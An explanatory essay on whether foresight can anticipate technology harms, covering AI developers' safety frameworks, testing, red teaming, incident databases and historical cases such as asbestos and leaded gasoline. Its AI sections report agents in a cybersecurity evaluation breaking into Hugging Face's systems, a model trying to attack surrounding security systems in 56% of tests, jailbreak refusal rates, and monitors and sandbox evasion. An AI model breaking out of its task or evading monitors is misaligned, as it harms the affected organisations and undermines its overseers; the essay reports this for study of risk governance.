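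So developers can know the kinds of harm to expect without knowing the details, and Collingridge seems to have allowed for this. Genus and Stirling point out that, on his account, knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even before anyone knows how the new technology will work in practice. For example, companies were already losing sensitive data before chatbots existed, which is a good reason to expect leaks from a companion app.

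Some harms depend on a detail that nobody knows at the time. A carmaker in 1908 who expected dirty exhaust would still have had no reason to study lead. Other harms are unknown only to the designers. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote Collingridge's dilemma but suspect that researchers often miss harms through failures of imagination. If a more varied group would have identified a harm at the time, the dilemma doesn't explain why the designers missed it.

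### Resilience as an alternative to prediction

Skeptics today focus on resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Collingridge wanted technology that people could easily correct, whereas resilience is mainly about preparing the society that uses it. In their 2026 essay with Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central.

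They argue that restricting a technology to prevent a harm depends on predicting that harm correctly, while good defenses help wherever the harm comes from. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved browsers and patching, rather than restricting access to computers. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker has help from AI.

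Others favor resilience for different reasons. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) presents a method for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. It argues that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, since much depends on how people deploy the model and at what scale. Jackson argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after the losses from accidents and misuse.

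Resilience also requires foresight, though less detailed foresight. Someone had to imagine an attacker ordering dangerous DNA before anyone could screen orders for it. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, which is in effect a forecast of where harm will occur. They also want governments to build early warning systems.

Resilience also helps less for people harmed before the defenses improve. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites, and that governments have done too little to build resilience. Although a backup can restore a chatbot's memory, some losses can't be repaired afterward, such as a teenager's loss of three years of friendships.

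### How mature a technology has to be

Rahwan and colleagues take a middle position. Their "Science Fiction Science" puts people in simulated futures to study how they might behave with a new technology. According to Fröhling and colleagues, Rahwan's group holds that such simulations become informative only at about level 4 on the Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (systems in full operation). On this view, a technology below level 4 is too speculative for people to imagine its long-term or disruptive effects.

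Fröhling and colleagues rate the companion chatbot at level 9, an AI toy at 7 and a "griefbot", which imitates a dead person, at 5. They rate a hypothetical app for ordering one's own death at 2. On Rahwan's view, a simulation could be informative about life with the griefbot but not with the death app. Fröhling and colleagues included the death app to see whether AI agents could overcome that limit.

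If Rahwan's group is right, there is a period when a technology is mature enough to study and still easy to change. But the readiness scale measures whether a technology works, not how far society has adapted to it. A companion chatbot reaches level 9 once a company runs it for ordinary customers, long before anyone can know how growing up with one affects a person.

### Is a frontier model early or late?

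Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. For a general-purpose model, the stage depends on whether one looks at the model or its uses. The model may be in full operation, with other companies' products built on it, before people have invented many of its uses. Boyarskaya and colleagues give an older example, in which researchers built software to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and others later used such software to predict suicidal intent. An assessment of the original product would probably have considered the risk of unfair ratings but not the risk of failing to identify a suicidal person.

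This could combine the worst of both stages, because the model is already expensive to change while its effects are still unknown. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and correct some mistakes quickly, which is much of the appeal of staged release.

Asking whether a particular decision is early or late is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole technology is. If the chatbot company makes a mistake about how long its product should remember a conversation, it can correct that next month. It can't take back the model's weights once it publishes them, so any foresight about that decision has to come first, however rough.

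## The case for relying on testing, threat models and staged release

Once developers have a working model, they can measure things that workshop participants could only guess at. They can test what the model does, use threat models to decide which results matter, and release the model to a few people to see how they use it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

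A developer can think foresight has some value and still accept this argument, as long as it believes an extra hour or dollar would do more good spent on testing than on foresight.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer starts with a risk domain, then defines a threat model, a capability threshold, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a good example because the company published much of its reasoning.

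The choice of risk domains rules out most harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it can measure that capability and identify a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version, but the company still applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra a few weeks later.

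OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses a threat model in which severe cyber harm could come from a malicious user directing the model or from the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. A model that removes the bottlenecks limiting attackers today reaches the "High" threshold and needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It then needs safeguards during development too.

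Astra scored 100% on a standard test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and exploited them. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

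OpenAI then chose safeguards for each pathway. It trained Astra to refuse more requests and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, to guard against malicious users. To guard against misbehavior by the model itself, it added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release during this work. It released the model broadly on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

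Managers can use the results of such tests to see whether a safeguard is improving. When OpenAI's testers tried to get around the models' rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, so the chance of stopping one isn't 91.5%. If someone made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards might catch those that got past the model, so the attacker's true chance of success could be much lower.

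Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) has thresholds for four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and automated research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that gives the test results, safeguards and remaining risk for each threat model, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Some thresholds don't depend on a test score. For example, Anthropic would treat the automated research threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause.

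Anthropic has become less willing to commit to a response in advance. It originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. But a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

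Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a level for manipulation that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Of the three companies' thresholds, this one is the closest to the dangers of a companion chatbot.

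All the later steps depend on the threat models, because developers can't build a test for a harm that nobody has described. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models. That claim is hard to check from inside the company, and outside raters have given developers low scores for their search for unknown risks. OpenAI's criteria also exclude any harm that nobody can measure. Both companies address less catastrophic harms through other policies and research.

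### Measuring how much a model helps

People in a scenario exercise can imagine a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, but they can't measure how much the chatbot would help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet on harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus.

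Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

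This estimate is rough, but it is much more useful for choosing safeguards than a story in which the novice simply succeeds. It also corrects a mistake developers could make by relying on written biology tests, on which AI models had already done very well.

The trial has serious limits. Only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It can't show how many people would try to make a weapon, or how much AI would help a trained biologist. Developers have also replaced the mid-2025 models with much stronger ones, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

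Researchers can fix several of these problems by repeating the trial with more people and newer models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on a similar comparison between a novice with the model and a novice with the tools available in 2021.

### Watching real use

Staged release can begin long before the public sees a product. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes containing models during research, monitoring them closely once the company uses them internally, and protecting against misuse when outsiders get access. At each stage, the developer can learn how people actually use the model, which may differ from what it expected. In 2022, for example, OpenAI reported that people had misused its language models in ways it had not anticipated.

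A small release is more likely to miss harms that are rare or slow to develop. Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes seriously distressed when the companion chatbot forgets an earlier conversation. If the company releases it to 100 people, it has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95%. But if the harm takes a year to develop, a six-week release will miss it however many people take part.

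When something goes wrong, the developer can turn the incident into a test. AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI then built a simulation from the evaluation's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that copied the evaluation's conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI can now run the same check on every new model.

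The incident is also evidence against relying on tests alone, since a test caused the harm. OpenAI had already given a general warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but the company hadn't used them in the original test.

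OpenAI has since extended its demands to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It would like these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but it acknowledges that matching those industries' rigor will be difficult.

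### Records of actual harm

Developers can also learn from other companies' failures. Incident databases collect reports of harm that AI systems have already caused, so they depend much less on imagination. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used one of these databases to identify six ways that AI causes harm. Three are intentional: people build harmful systems, misuse ordinary ones, or attack AI systems. The other three are unintentional: the AI makes a mistake, the people overseeing it fail to catch a problem, or an organization uses a system in a setting where it does damage even though it works as designed, which CSET calls an integration harm.

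CSET found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involved systems built for a single purpose. This poses a difficulty for safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. CSET warns that focusing only on models could neglect integration harms and failures of human oversight. In the veterans' chatbot example, the loss of human counseling would be an integration harm.

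Defenders of the frameworks can reply that past incidents are a poor guide to disasters that have never happened, and nobody wants to wait for an AI-assisted pandemic before preparing for one. OpenAI similarly says in its 2025 framework that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, asked whether existing filters would have prevented more ordinary failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected 68 in which enough of the conversation was public. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. The researchers rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation to remove the misbehavior, then ran both versions through ten filters and, for comparison, three general-purpose AI models.

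| Filter or model | Failures caught (of 68) | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught more failures than any other filter, but it also flagged about half of the corrected conversations, which would make it hard to use in a real product. Many filters evaluated messages one at a time and missed problems that developed over a conversation. They also could not check facts, although misinformation was the most common failure.

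The general-purpose models did better partly because they received whole conversations and a list of ten hazards to look for. Le Jeune and colleagues derived that list from the incidents themselves, so the models might do worse on a new kind of failure. All of these products date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may catch far more.

The RealHarm collection also leaves out many harms. Le Jeune and colleagues counted only harm to the company that ran the chatbot, usually damage to its reputation, and only failures visible in a published conversation. A user who gradually stopped seeing friends would almost certainly not appear. Le Jeune and colleagues want to start from the evidence, but they also recommend combining incident data with frameworks that identify theoretical risks before those risks cause incidents.

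### Would broader testing be enough?

Deliberate abuse caused 15% of the RealHarm incidents, while flaws in the model caused 76%. The sample is too small and selective to settle where red teams should look, but the figures are one reason to ask whether red teams should do more than imitate attackers.

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teaming has narrowed to faults in finished models. They also report that most employees who work as red teamers have limited knowledge of languages, culture, law or ethics, and that most testing is only in English. They want red teams involved at seven stages, from the first idea to the product's retirement. At the design stage, a red team for the companion chatbot would ask whether users might come to rely on it too much. At retirement, the team could ask what the company owes people who have confided in the chatbot for years.

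*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI red teams for not imitating realistic attackers. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers reported planning before the exercise or scanning the system for weaknesses, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported attacking an AI component. Real attackers go after whichever part is weakest. Someone who wanted a chatbot's stored secrets might find it easier to trick an employee into giving up a password than to fool the chatbot.

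Published papers may not reflect everything companies do. Still, better testing could address this complaint without a foresight exercise. Sinha and colleagues recommend merging the two kinds of red team and borrowing cybersecurity's formal rules, threat models and tools. They also suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists when a test covers psychological or social harm. OpenAI's tests of Astra already went beyond the model's answers by checking whether it would attack the systems around it.

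The complaint about narrowness is harder to answer with testing alone. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced its chatbot in a randomly chosen half of its clinics for a year and counted how many veterans kept their counseling appointments. The trial would show how many people, if any, the chatbot drew away from counseling, which no workshop could do. But the department would count appointments only if someone suspected that attendance might fall, which takes some foresight, though perhaps only a few minutes of thought.

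Even a good trial couldn't show whether officials would cut the counseling budget three years after every clinic had adopted the chatbot. A developer could look for such a harm in advance with the early premortems that Majumdar and colleagues recommend, but that would be structured foresight, even if the developer called it red teaming.

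## The case that warnings are plentiful and action is scarce

Some people think that somebody usually sees a harm coming and warns about it, but years pass before anyone acts. Advocates and skeptics of foresight, by contrast, both tend to assume that the hard part is knowing what will go wrong.

The main source for this view is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards such as asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The agency asked specialists to date the first warnings about each hazard, describe the response and set out the costs. Its director wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. A second volume followed in 2013, bringing the total to 34 case studies. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who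 started the project, counts only five that describe precautionary action. Both volumes argue for the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned about asbestos in 1898, about twenty years after large-scale mining began in Canada. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes the evidence: doctors had linked lung injuries to a group of dusty trades that included asbestos work, and a government medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles.

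A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people who had worked in one room of an asbestos factory. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were reportedly doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

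By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, while British inspectors still thought the evidence was insufficient. The inspectors changed their minds after medical journals reported several cases in the 1920s. A government survey of 363 workers, published in 1930, found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Dust rules came into force in 1931 but covered only part of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions up to 1968. Researchers established a high risk of lung cancer in 1955 and linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, in 1960. Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999.

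A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims would have been spared.

The diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, which made it easier to wait. By then the factories had usually become less dusty, so managers could blame the deaths on past conditions, and nobody could prove otherwise for another few decades. The healthy retired workers at the company's pensioners' party seemed to confirm this, but only workers who had survived could be there.

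In *Too little, too late?*, Bartrip (1998) objects that this history depends on hindsight. The asbestos passage in the women inspectors' report for 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page volume. Leading books on occupational disease barely mentioned asbestos, and the British asbestos industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921. Bartrip sees no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s. Rules followed within about three years after inspectors began a serious inquiry in 1928.

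Bartrip is persuasive about the early period. Someone reading that volume in 1900 had no obvious reason to single out those six lines from all the other hazards it described. But the objection doesn't explain why the government hardly enforced its own rules after 1930, when it had its own survey. Even counting from then, Britain took 69 years to ban asbestos.

### Leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline is stronger evidence, because people predicted harm to the public before anyone had observed it. In the early 1920s, General Motors chemists chose tetraethyl lead as an additive to stop engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service in 1922 calling the additive a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon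 General asked about the risk, General Motors' chief chemist replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had collected experimental data.

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other, and 35 more showed severe neurological symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers said there was no evidence of danger to the public. Several public health experts answered that the companies should have to show the lead additive was safe before selling it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

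Sales stopped while an expert committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the manufacturer and General Motors ran and paid for all the research on the additive.

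That ended in 1965, when Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to date the Earth, reported that modern people carried hundreds of times more of it than their preindustrial ancestors. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so when General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit them, it had its own reason to want lead out of gasoline. In 1973, US regulators ordered a gradual reduction, 51 years after Clark's letter. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

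This history fits poorly with Collingridge's dilemma, because a chemist could foresee the harm by 1922, when the product was still new. Clark didn't need to know the details, because people had understood for centuries that lead was poisonous. Nobody knew how much harm small doses would do, but the committee had asked for the research that could have shown it.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

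Neither case shows that officials should act on every warning, since some warnings are wrong. Emery Hayhurst, a health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer of leaded gasoline, defended the fuel in 1925. He privately shared the worries about lead, but he wrote that the same argument would apply to "the thousand and one other poisons and hazards" of modern civilization.

The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such cases in the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*,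 by Hansen and Tickner, presents the study in the 2013 volume.

They counted a case as a false alarm if authorities had regulated a suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and on journal articles if neither had reviewed the question.

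| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all American:

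- **Swine flu:** In 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the program over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came, and the program and its lawsuits cost over $200 million.
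- **Saccharin:** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 products had to carry a warning. Most scientists now agree that it does not have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation:** The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found such food safe for consumers, but approvals were slow to resume.
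- **Southern corn leaf blight:** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to destroy much of the crop again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the officials were foolish. Nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin's effect was peculiar to rats. But they criticize the swine flu decision for shutting out dissent. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

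### Does the low count hold up?

The requirement for regulation excludes some obvious false alarms. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, and large studies found no link, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner excluded such scares because they were testing whether precaution leads governments to over-regulate. The requirement is fair for that purpose, but it means their results can't show how often warnings are wrong.

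They require high confidence because a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. This is also reasonable, but it leaves 32 cases undecided. They classed another 32 as either real risks or false alarms, and four of these, or one in eight, were false alarms. If the undecided cases eventually split evenly between the two, the figure would be 20 in 64, or nearly one in three.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers called uncertain risks "real" without proof of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a disputed statistical association as a cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would also explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, complains that "high confidence" was the researchers'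 own judgment and that they left genetically modified crops among the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort some cases differently and published the whole list so that they could try, but doubt that the main result would change.

The study shows that most of the critics' favorite examples of needless regulation were poor ones. It can't be used to estimate what share of warnings proved correct, because it started from complaints about regulation rather than a list of everything people had warned about.

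The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* recommends acting on weaker evidence, and cites the four cases to suggest that the risk of false alarms is smaller than people claim. But Hansen and Tickner say the number of false alarms may be low partly because regulators already try hard to avoid them. Suppose a regulator receives 100 warnings, 30 of them sound. It might make one mistake if it acts only on the ten with the best evidence, but it will make 70 if it acts on all of them.

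The agency accepts that there would be more false alarms but thinks they would be worth it. A government can lift a mistaken precaution once research has cleared the product, but it can't reverse the extinction of a species. This argument works well for a warning label on a sweetener but less well for a mass vaccination, because nobody could undo the deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### Which warnings get a response?

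Most cases in the two volumes are hazards already known to have turned out badly. Anyone who starts from a disaster and searches the archives will probably find a warning, even if it is only six lines long. The search won't show how many similar warnings came to nothing, or how many disasters came without one. The agency concedes in its preface that asbestos cancers and ozone layer damage took people by surprise.

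Many of the warnings also involved little foresight, because Deane, Murray and the French inspector were reporting illness that had already occurred. Gee's examples of fairly quick action followed injuries too. They involved DES (a drug prescribed in pregnancy), vinyl chloride (an ingredient of plastic) and the pesticide DBCP. In each case, four to seven people with a very rare cancer or a reduced sperm count were enough to bring prompt regulation.

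So officials can act quickly when an injury is unusual and easy to trace. They have done much worse with harms that are delayed or spread thinly over many people, which are the harms for which foresight would be most useful. There are exceptions, such as Johnson & Johnson, which stopped using ozone-depleting gases in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

Gee lists seven barriers between warning and action. Three concern power and politics: opposition from large companies, short-term thinking, and failure to involve the public. Better analysis could help with the other four, which are more technical and include poor estimates of the costs of action and inaction. At the 1925 conference, for example, the Surgeon General had meant to discuss alternatives to lead, but nobody did so in depth, even though two dozen countries were already using other additives,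 mostly alcohol. A good technology assessment would have given everyone there a comparison of lead with the alternatives.

### What this would mean for AI

If the agency's view is right, better foresight alone would change little at an AI company. For instance, OpenAI had warned about sandboxes in general terms, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a longer list of possible harms would not have switched on the missing safeguards.

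The company with the companion chatbot would do better to decide before launch how it will respond to evidence of harm. It could fund a study by researchers it doesn't control, name the person who must respond to their findings, and commit to acting if the harm reaches a set level. For example, it could commit to limiting the length of conversations if, after a year, heavy users see their friends 10% less often than similar people without the chatbot.

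It would also have to guard against the excuse, which worked for asbestos, that things have since improved. Suppose the study takes three years and finds that the 2027 version caused people to lose friendships. By 2030 the company will have replaced that model several times, and its managers can say, perhaps sincerely, that the new one is much better. Unless the company has agreed in advance that findings about an old version apply to the new one until someone shows otherwise, the researchers will have to start again.

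## How well past technology assessments named the harms that followed

A fair test of foresight has to start with past predictions, including forgotten ones, and check which came true. The histories of asbestos and leaded gasoline don't provide such a test because they start with a disaster and trace it back to a warning. Researchers have tested several lists of predicted inventions this way but have rarely tested predictions of harm, and success at predicting inventions is weak evidence of success at predicting harms.

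### Why old warnings are hard to score

Many warnings are too vague to be wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) warned Congress that abuse of small surveillance devices "may become a serious problem", but gave no date and no test of seriousness. It also concluded that systems were becoming less vulnerable to break-ins in some ways and more vulnerable in others, which no later event could contradict. The study foresaw nearly everything if every "may" counts as a prediction, but it made very few firm predictions.

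A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, and so look mistaken. In 1965, social scientists proposed a National Data Center to combine statistics from all federal agencies. Members of Congress feared that officials would misuse so much personal data, and the government never built the center. GAO describes two later projects that raised similar fears. Congress stopped FEDNET, a joint computer purchase by two agencies, after opposition in 1974. A new computer system for the tax service ended in 1978, with privacy among the main issues.

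The Office of Technology Assessment had published a preliminary study of that tax system in March 1977. Nobody can tell how much influence the study had. But anyone who scored these warnings in 1980 would have found that none of the three feared systems had caused harm, so all three warnings would have looked like false alarms.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) found that agencies were linking their separate electronic files so quickly that a "de facto national database" was forming anyway. By then, the warnings of the 1960s looked at least partly right.

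The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) instead proposes judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a sensible goal for a manager, but it is even harder to measure than accuracy, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without the forecast.

The choice of cases also matters, as it did with the early asbestos warnings. Anyone who searches old reports for resemblances to the present will find them, so the best protection is to collect the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

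### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wanted to foresee the effects of new communications technology, so he began by checking how well people had foreseen the effects of the telephone. His research group at MIT collected predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what had happened by the 1970s. They asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong and why. Pool published the results in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

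The best forecasts mostly came from people who understood the equipment and also had to work out who would pay for it. In 1878, when most telephones came in pairs joined by a private wire, Alexander Graham Bell told investors about a network that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. Others expected the telephone to bring concerts and news to paying audiences. A company in Budapest did this for decades, but most customers wanted to talk to each other.

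Asking who will pay rules out many technically possible futures. It can also help identify harms. For example, asking who would pay for the secrets stored in a companion chatbot quickly brings to mind blackmailers and divorce lawyers.

Bell and his partners also had a company they could use to make their forecast come true, so their success partly reflects power rather than foresight. Social effects were harder to predict, and predictions about them are still harder to score, because the telephone often had opposite effects. It let managers move their offices from the factory to downtown towers, but it also made it easier for people and businesses to leave for the suburbs. People who predicted either denser or more scattered cities could therefore claim to have been right.

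*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader set of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field didn't help.

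Pool found that knowledgeable people did best, but the best forecasters in that study combined technical with commercial knowledge, whereas Wise looked at technical expertise. This difference may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Pool also found few successful forecasts, and some came from people whose company went on to dominate the industry. Wise's result on effects matters more here because every harm is an effect.

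### Scores for inventions and dates

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For Albright's 2002 review of the list, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and each fall in cost made further innovation cheaper. Forecasters in that field could get many forecasts right by assuming that these trends would continue.

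But extending a trend in computing power doesn't show what people will do with the computers. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) describes the historian Jill Lepore's review of another set of forecasts, made in 1968. She found that people had since invented most of the predicted machines, but that most of these had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text, and operate distant computers, almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he admitted, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

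Even if every prediction on a list like Kahn and Wiener's came true, that would be little evidence that forecasters could foresee harm. The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as predicting a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread, which leaves out its effects on people.

Delphi surveys have mostly forecast scientific and technical advances, which were also the main subject of the early studies by the RAND Corporation, where the method was developed. The most thorough early criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments.

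Sackman found that vague questions in Delphi studies produced ambiguous answers. Organizers had no consistent way to decide who was an expert, and experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. Sackman thought the convergence of answers between rounds, which Delphi's supporters pointed to, came from group suggestion rather than real agreement. Nobody had good reason to trust the forecasts until researchers checked them against independent evidence. He recommended that companies and governments drop conventional Delphi, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking.

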